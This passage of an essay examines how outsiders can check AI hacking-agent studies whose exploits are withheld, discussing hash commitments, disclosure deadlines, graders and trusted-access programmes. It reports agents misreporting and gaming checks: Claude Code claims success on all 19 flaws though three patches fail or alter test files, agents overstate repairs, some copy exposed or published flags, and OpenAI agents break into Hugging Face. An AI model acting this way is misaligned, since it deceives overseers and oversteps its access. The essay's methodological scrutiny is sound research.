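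As with the Android apps, public details weaken this protection. A table in the paper lists every flaw whose official fix left a gap, with the project's name and the type of weakness. A reader can compare that list with the released inputs to work out which ones are missing. The exploiting agent's code is also public. Because capable agents can rebuild an exploit from a fix or even a rumour, the withheld inputs may be easy to recreate.

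### Who gets to see withheld material

Controlled access lets some people check material that is too dangerous to publish. Iranmanesh and colleagues let maintainers and researchers request the withheld inputs, but give no criteria for approving requests. The people who hold the material usually decide, based on who the applicant is, why they need it and whether it will be safe with them. It is easier to judge a request from BoxLift's maintainer than one from a company that sells hacking tools to governments or a student without a well-known supervisor.

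The objection is that such decisions favour people with connections. Data from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show how this can happen. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, used 19 Java flaws from the contest to compare kinds of patching agent. The general coding tool Claude Code repaired the most flaws, 16 of the 19, while the best specialised system repaired 13. Claude Code had reported success on all 19, but three of its patches failed the full tests or changed the test files.

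A sceptical reader could not rerun those three cases, because the contest's organisers restricted access to the data and the researchers could not share the programs, flaws or proofs of vulnerability. The researchers published only their own code and instructions. Three of the four had helped build one of the contest's finalist systems, which may explain how they had the data. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote their overview of the contest as a joint project of competitors and organisers, also thank DARPA for full access to the challenge code and competition data. Both groups were well qualified to study the contest, but an outsider who doubted either paper could not check it in the same way.

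The restriction had one scientific benefit, because both models in the patching study came out before the contest data became public and so could not have memorised the answers. It has since ended for at least some of the data, and anyone can now download the challenges from AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* and build on them. A temporary restriction like this harms readers much less than a permanent one, if the release comes while the results still matter.

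Companies face the same objection when they restrict a model. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Partners at first asked for confidentiality agreements, which kept their findings inside the programme, Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators, most of them outside the programme, privately pressed for wider sharing. Anthropic later loosened the agreements.

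Approval doesn't guarantee useful access either. The *MobileCybench* team had joined Anthropic's programme for verified security researchers, but Anthropic's safeguards still refused requests in 25.0% of the Opus 4.8 runs and 42.4% of the Opus 5 runs for which the team had transcripts. Most of those runs ended with the refusal. The two Claude scores therefore understate what the models could do without the safeguards, and the team does not estimate by how much.

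Private material can also leak. During the Hugging Face incident, private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset. Each additional copy increases this risk, which is a reason to let approved readers run tests on the researchers' server instead of sending them the files.

Publishing the rules in advance makes favouritism easier to spot. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for independent tests of AI systems, requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy. For example, the non-profit evaluator Transluce adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Transluce normally tells the developer about a security flaw first and makes it public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait because the developer is making a real effort to fix it.

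That rule applies to flaws that are clearly undesirable, could soon help attackers cause harm and have a feasible technical fix. For behavioural flaws, such as a model's tendency to flatter users, Transluce decides case by case, because secrecy may protect nobody and consumers may benefit from knowing. It may also hold back:

- details that would mainly help attackers;
- some of its attack prompts, so that it can check whether a developer fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the published examples;
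- personal information;
- anything covered by a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

The last exception is the most worrying for outside readers, because the company under test may have written the agreement. The policy's definition covers flaws in AI systems, so it would not include the flaw in BoxLift if an agent found it during a Transluce test. An evaluator that tests hacking agents therefore needs a second set of rules for flaws in the software the agents attack.

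### Proving a date without revealing the flaw

Suppose the researchers want credit for finding BoxLift's flaw in April, but the fix won't ship until July. They can use a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code. It is infeasible to work out the file from the code, or to find a second file with the same code.

The researchers write a document $m$ that describes the flaw and includes the exploit. They also generate a long random value $r$, join the two together and calculate

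$$h = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "followed by". In April they publish only $h$, somewhere they can't change the date. In July they publish $r$ and $m$, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches $h$, the document has not changed since April.

Without the random value $r$, an attacker could test guesses at $m$ by hashing them. If $m$ is a single line naming a program, a function and a type of flaw, then 1,000 programs, 1,000 functions in each and 100 types of flaw give 100 million possible lines, which an ordinary computer could hash within minutes. If $r$ has 256 random bits, the attacker would also have to guess which of about $10^{77}$ values it takes. Each document needs its own $r$, because revealing a shared $r$ for one document would make the others easier to guess.

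The match proves that someone had the document in April, but the flaw it describes might be harmless, or the exploit might never have worked. The hash also can't show whether an agent or a person found the flaw. And researchers could publish hashes of 100 guesses and later reveal only the three that were right. To rule this out, they should state in general terms what each hash covers and eventually account for every hash, including those of wrong guesses.

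When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it explained in a technical report that over 99% of the flaws it had found still had no patch, so it could describe only a few. For many of the others, it published a hash of the details and promised to reveal them after a fix. According to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the hashes used the standard SHA-3 function and covered exploits as well as flaws, and Anthropic would replace each hash with a link to the underlying document.

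This was a reasonable use of the method because it stopped Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding and gave attackers no useful information. But a reader in April could not tell a hash of a critical flaw from a hash of a false alarm. The claim that the model had found large numbers of serious flaws still rested on Anthropic's word and the few examples it could describe.

### Whether 90 days still makes sense

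A 90-day wait works best if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Suppose $n$ attackers are looking, and each has an independent chance $p$ of finding it within that time. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 50 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 5%. If agents raise each attacker's chance to 5%, it becomes 92%. These figures are invented, but the *MobileCybench* results suggest that agents tend to find the same flaws. All five agents exploited the same four of the 19 flaws, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. If one agent has found a flaw like these, researchers should assume that an attacker's agent can find it too, which is a reason to set a shorter deadline.

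Maintainers are struggling to keep up with reports of flaws. Since early 2026, the number of reports to bug-bounty platforms has more than doubled, and some programmes have stopped paying rewards. Nextcloud, whose chat app is one of the 13 in the benchmark, suspended its payments in April. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were recent, so the share should rise, but publishing every flaw still unpatched after 90 days would give attackers thousands of flaws to try to exploit.

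Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* acknowledges that the speed and scale of AI discovery create new difficulties. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard opened, the security firm VulnCheck found that Anthropic had not disclosed ten flaws that were past its own 90-day deadline, and that another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days. VulnCheck also thought that parts of the policy contradicted each other. Waiting may have protected users in those ten cases, but if a finder lets deadlines pass without explanation, maintainers have less reason to hurry and users don't learn that they are at risk.

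A single deadline for every flaw no longer makes much sense. Researchers could instead set each deadline by asking several agents to look for the flaw without hints. If most find it within hours, researchers should send the maintainers a report at once, with a tested patch and a short deadline. If none does, a longer deadline is safer. Transluce's rule of extending a deadline only for developers who are making an effort would fit either case. Researchers with hundreds of findings should also send the most serious ones first, at a rate the maintainers can handle.

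Gaps in a fix can outlast any of these deadlines. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 gaps in official fixes that maintainers later closed, and half had stayed open for more than about two years. Before publishing an exploit for BoxLift, researchers should therefore attack the patched version too and report any bypass privately.

A deadline doesn't help if nobody maintains the program. Two of the projects to which Iranmanesh and colleagues reported open gaps had been inactive for more than two years. Keeping the details secret won't get these programs fixed, and publishing them would help attackers exploit flaws that remain open. The researchers could still tell users, without describing the flaws, that the programs no longer receive security fixes and that they should replace them.

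## What outsiders can still check

While a flaw stays secret, outsiders can judge a study only by what the research team has released. That may be everything except one exploit, or only a table of scores.

### Four levels of checking

Suppose researchers asked an agent to repair BoxLift, the invented archive extractor, 50 times and reported that 30 patches passed the grader. An outsider could check this claim at four levels:

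| Level | What the outsider does | A mistake this could reveal | What blocks it if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the tables | Counts the results and repeats the sums | The paper gives 30 out of 50 as 65% | The result of each run |
| Re-grade saved submissions | Puts the same 50 patches through the grader again | A patch passed although BoxLift no longer opens any archive | The patches, the grader or the vulnerable program |
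| Rerun the agents | Gives the same task to the same agent | The agent was lucky, or the prompt contained a hint | The prompt, the harness, the grader or the vulnerable program |
| Repeat the study on new targets | Runs a similar test on other extractors | The agent does well only on BoxLift | The method, or the way the researchers chose BoxLift |

Outsiders can sometimes rerun a study without being able to check its original scores. With the *MobileCybench* release, for example, anyone can run new agents on the apps, but nobody outside the team can test the unpublished exploits behind its scores.

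Rerunning the agents is a weaker check than re-grading, because they do different things each time. *MobileCybench* ran every combination of agent, app, attacker role and access to source code twice. The first attempt succeeded in 63 combinations, and the second also succeeded in 47 of those. An outsider who reran a genuine success once would therefore fail to reproduce it about a quarter of the time.

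Re-grading avoids most of this uncertainty because the exploit stays the same. The team re-graded its own results after editing five of the 34 probes that had detected attacks. All the corrections together removed one success, because a probe had been too loose, and restored another, after a technical fault was fixed, so the total did not change.

### A study of secret flaws

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, by Heldt, Turk and colleagues, shows how much a team can release when its targets are secret. The team built five private test environments, four around flaws it had investigated and one around a protocol variant it created. Some of the flaws were still unpatched when the agents tried to exploit and repair them.

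Seven combinations of model and harness took part. The graders awarded each attack and repair a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit. The average scores were:

| Private environment | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

The team separately tested three agents on 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public. Here each attack or repair either passed or failed:

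| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repairs minus attacks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

The team released the anonymised outcomes, the scripts that turn them into the paper's tables, and a list of file hashes. It withheld the private programs, exploits, patches and traces, as well as the test inputs and the detailed scoring rules.

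With this material, an outsider can recompute the tables. For GPT-5.5, the difference between repairs and attacks is

$$\frac{178 - 201}{209} = -0.110$$

or −11.0 percentage points, as the paper says. The paper also divides the 209 flaws into ten types and an unclassified group, and those results add up to the same 201 and 178. These sums rule out a slip in the arithmetic.

The published results don't show whether the 178 repairs were good. A repair passed if the patch applied, the program built and the observable signs of the exploit disappeared. The test didn't check whether the program still worked, so crude patches could pass. If some did, the true gap between attack and repair is larger than 11 points.

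It is similarly unclear whether all 201 attacks were real exploits. An attack passed if it reproduced the observable signs of the exploit. If a crash was enough, some of the attacks proved only that a vulnerability existed. An outsider could settle both questions by re-grading the patches and attacks, but not by repeating the subtraction.

The private environments leave more room for doubt. No agent earned any credit for a repair in environment C or D0. Those flaws may be very hard to repair, or the graders may reject patches that work. Agents claimed a complete repair in 12 private repair records, and the grader gave less than full marks in 9 of them. Heldt and colleagues interpret this as agents overstating their success, which is plausible, but readers can't rule out grading mistakes without seeing the patches.

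The team tested some of its graders. For one task, it ran 41 checks on different versions of the program. Three security checks correctly failed the vulnerable version and passed a reference repair. Seven checks passed a version that no longer worked, although a separate control rejected it. In another experiment, the team discarded two of 50 runs because the tests contained errors. The team was right to report these problems, but outsiders can't look for others.

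### What 115 wins in 117 rounds can mean

Heldt and colleagues also had attacking and defending agents take turns on the private programs. The attacker could read the defender's patch before trying to get around it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the source code.

The attacker's 115 wins could include broken patches as well as new exploits, because the attacker also won whenever the patched program failed to build or stopped working properly. The total alone therefore doesn't show that AI-written repairs almost never hold. If most of the wins came from broken patches, the defender was bad at programming, and maintainers would need better tests. If most came from new exploits, attackers can get around repairs that otherwise work, and maintainers would need to search more deeply for related flaws.

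Outsiders can't separate the two using the released outcomes. Heldt and colleagues reviewed the patches in detail for only five rounds, so they don't give a split either. Another of their measurements is easier to interpret. After the original exploit had stopped working, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 periods between changes to the program, or about 18%. These periods include unfinished patches, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 115 out of 117 (98%), but it is a reason not to treat 98% as the chance of getting around a working repair.

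Repeating the study on new programs wouldn't necessarily confirm or refute its results. The team chose software it knew well. Agents did better at repair in two private environments and better at attack in three. If another team found the opposite pattern, the cause might be a difference between the programs. To compare them properly, that team would need to know what kinds of flaw the original environments contained, which the first team withheld to protect the affected software.

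### Why a captured flag is not enough

Even a reliable grader can give credit for the wrong achievement. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It has 898 patched flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of one flaw and a proof of vulnerability. It has to run code it shouldn't be able to run and use that code to read a secret flag.

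Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in the main test, but only 157 of them by exploiting the flaw it had been given. It captured the remaining 69 in other ways. Sometimes an agent came across a more useful flaw close to the original one. More rarely, it abandoned the original flaw as unusable and searched the program for a new one.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Share |
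|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |

If the researchers had looked only at the flags, all 69 would have counted as successes, Mythos Preview would have scored 25.2% instead of 17.5%, and GPT-5.5 would have seemed much closer to it. The higher score fairly measures whether an agent can break into a program by any means, but maintainers who want to know if a particular flaw is dangerous need the lower one.

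This table gives GPT-5.5's share as 56.7%, which would fit 119 successes, not the 120 reported. The error hardly matters, but readers can catch it by recomputing the share because the paper prints both counts.

Outsiders would need the traces to check the figure of 157. Wang and colleagues used two agents as judges, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge read the trace and the exploit, and people settled disagreements. Two of the researchers checked a sample and reached a verdict on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge matched all 58 verdicts and the Claude judge matched 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge gave credit for an exploit of an unrelated flaw.

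Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview tests, and only the Claude judge scored them. In the sample, the judge had wrongly credited two of the 28 runs that used an unrelated flaw. At the same rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, but two errors are too few for a reliable estimate. An outsider could count the actual mistakes by reading the traces, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether outsiders can get them.

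Traces would also clear up a disagreement about the prompts. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that all the models had identical prompts. Both statements could be true if Cheng and colleagues meant only the main prompt, but readers can't tell whether the extra file helped.

### Reading the order of events

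Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured how often this kind of problem occurs. They ran six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench, and collected 1,056 correct flags. They then traced where each flag had come from:

1. They put every action and its output in order, including the work of any helper agents.
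2. A language model labelled each step with a stage of a penetration test, such as gathering information or exploitation.
3. They located the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag.
4. If the attack came first and the target then revealed the flag, they counted the success as backed by an attack. If the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, people examined the case.

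| How the agent got the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, and a person confirmed this | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the flags in the last row, 151 of about 170, were exposed in the test environment, so the agent could read them without an attack. Another 17 came from memory or an outside source. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target but found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag. An ordinary grader would count that run as a success.

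The 16.2% may be somewhat too high, because an easy challenge may require little more than finding an exposed flag. Security researchers who reviewed a sample without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine attack, but only 86.7% of the verdicts that the trace showed no exploit. Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking.

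These findings are also relevant to redaction. Milner and colleagues tried to identify the unsupported flags without reconstructing the whole run. A search for telltale commands picked out 29.0% of the unsupported flags, but also 28.2% of those backed by an attack. Simple statistics about each run did little better than chance. The same command can be legitimate analysis or a lucky discovery of an exposed flag, depending on what came before it.

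Researchers who withhold traces can't make up for it by publishing the number of commands or the tools used. A redacted trace that keeps the order of steps and shows where the flag first appeared would be much more useful, even without the exploit.

### The dispute over GPT-4

A dispute from 2024 shows how long a result can remain uncertain without traces. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 tools and tested it on isolated copies of real software with 15 known flaws. When the agent could read the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions.

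Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could exploit known flaws by itself but was much worse at finding them. They told OpenAI before publishing and, at OpenAI's request, offered the prompts only to people who asked. They did not release the agent's code or outputs.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, suggested a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 might have looked up public exploits and adapted them. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. This was only one informal test, but it showed that the concern was reasonable.

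The fall from 87% to 7% fits both explanations, because a description helps an agent understand a flaw and also tells it what to search for. Fang and colleagues noted that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. This makes memorisation unlikely for those flaws but does not rule out web searches.

Readers couldn't fully check the percentages either. The paper reports that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 newer flaws when it wasn't given their descriptions, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage. Five out of nine would, but the paper doesn't say which nine.

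The traces would have shown whether the agent opened a page with an exploit before attacking. Publishing the prompts would not have settled this main question, because they show only what the agent was asked to do. Fang and colleagues could perhaps have honoured OpenAI's request by cutting the prompts from the traces and publishing the rest. Rohlf argued that releasing the material would endanger nobody. His case was strong for traces that only repeated public exploits, but weaker for the prompt, which someone could reuse against other software.

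Later work supports parts of both arguments. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that single agents still did poorly on flaws nobody had described to them, but that teams could exploit some. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07% and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. In ExploitGym, a filter blocked almost all of the web, but the strongest agents each wrote more than 100 exploits.

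Agents can now do what Fang and colleagues described. It remains unclear whether GPT-4 did so in 2024, because the success of later models doesn't show how GPT-4 solved those 13 tasks.

### When outsiders have the files but not the model

Even an outsider with all the files may not be able to rerun an experiment, because the company that owns the model controls how people use it. The main ExploitGym tests used *trusted-access programmes*, in which a company relaxes its safeguards for approved security researchers. OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program.

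A reader without approval to use GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters off could follow Wang and colleagues' paper exactly and score zero. With the filters off, the model exploited 120 of the intended flaws. When the researchers turned the default filters back on, 88.2% of the runs ended before the agent had used any tools, and the others made no progress towards an exploit.

The programmes don't remove every obstacle. The two Claude agents in *MobileCybench* often refused despite Anthropic's approval. Opus 4.8 refused in 21 of the 52 runs in which it had to build a malicious app, but in only 3 of the 44 in which it acted as a remote attacker. Differences between its two scores may therefore partly reflect how often it refused in each role.

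Researchers have to decide how to count runs in which the agent refuses the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts them as failures in its Cybench score and reports the refusal rate separately. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 30 and refuses in 40. Its score is 30%, but it would have been 70% if every refused attempt had otherwise succeeded. Readers can work out this range from the score and the refusal rate. If the score left out the refused runs, it would be 50%, and readers could not work out the range from it alone.

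A service may also switch models without stopping the run. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5 that sends refused requests to another model. In one set of trials on a protein-design task, Claude Opus 4.8 was already handling every request, and it refused too. Anyone who labels a run with the model they requested, instead of the one that responded, could attribute the results to the wrong model.

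Hosted models and harnesses can also change between the original study and the rerun. The *MobileCybench* logs don't record the exact version of each model the provider served. Within the study, 30 of the 100 Opus 4.8 runs used an older version of the harness. Nine of those 30 succeeded, compared with 14 of the other 70. That difference could easily be chance, but if a harness update did affect the results, the effect might be mistaken for a change in the model's ability.

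When an outsider reruns an agent and can't reproduce a published result, the reason is hard to determine. The original researchers may have made a mistake, or the outsider may have had bad luck, triggered a safeguard or used an updated model. If the grader is an ordinary program, an outsider can check saved exploits and patches without a language model or any company's permission, so these are often the most valuable files to show an approved reader.

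### Remedies

Researchers can restore some of these checks without publishing a dangerous exploit:

| Remedy | What it restores | What outsiders still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless twin of the private task | Re-grading and rerunning, on the twin | The results on the private task |
| Hosted re-grading | Re-grading of the original submissions, and tests of the real grader | How the agent reached its result |
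| An independent evaluator with full access | All four levels, for the evaluator | Whether the evaluator did the work well |
| Later release | All four levels, if the old models are still available | Anything private, until the release |

A *harmless twin* of BoxLift could be another extractor with a similar planted defect, released with its grader, reference exploit, patch and traces. An outsider could submit a program that extracts nothing and see whether the grader rejects it. Heldt and colleagues could make a twin of environment C to show that at least one patch can earn full marks there.

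A public twin of a private task should be similar enough to test the same skills, but a close copy might reveal the secret flaw. Researchers can reduce this conflict by running the same agents on both tasks and publishing both sets of scores. If the scores differ greatly, the twin is weak evidence about the private results. Similar scores would be encouraging, though the private grader could still contain an error.

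With *hosted re-grading*, the researchers keep the programs, grader and submissions on their own server. An outsider asks the server to grade a submission again and receives only the verdict. Outsiders could check the 115 attacker wins in the study by Heldt and colleagues this way. For each round, the server could report whether the patched program built, whether it still worked and whether an exploit succeeded, without revealing any code.

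If the flaw has no patch yet, the server shouldn't accept new exploits from strangers, since an attacker could use its verdicts to improve an exploit. It could still accept patches and deliberately broken programs, with a limit on attempts. Outsiders would have to trust that the server runs the original files, though hashes published with the paper would help show that nobody changed them.

An *independent evaluator* can also examine the traces. Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and gave all the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This verification is stronger evidence than a company's word, although Lee and Brumley had designed the benchmark and could have overlooked its weaknesses.

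An evaluator doesn't need to read every trace. If a fraction $p$ of the claimed successes are wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no mistakes is about

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If 10% of the successes were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no mistakes only about 4% of the time. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 30 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. The evaluator has to choose the sample, because researchers could otherwise offer their most convincing runs. The evaluator should also publish the sample size, the checks it made and any verdicts it would change.

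Heldt and colleagues invite other researchers to request access to their environments and promise to help with a full reproduction, subject to safeguards. If someone accepts, the most useful first steps would be to re-grade the patches from environments C and D0 and sort the 115 attacker wins by cause.

*Later release* would eventually let everyone do this. Heldt and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the exploits and patches. The first is to give maintainers time to deal with the flaws, which should take months. The second is to keep the solutions away from future models, which could justify secrecy for as long as anyone uses the tasks. Researchers could set a date for retiring each task. On that date they would release it, provided the flaw has been fixed, and replace it with a new private task.
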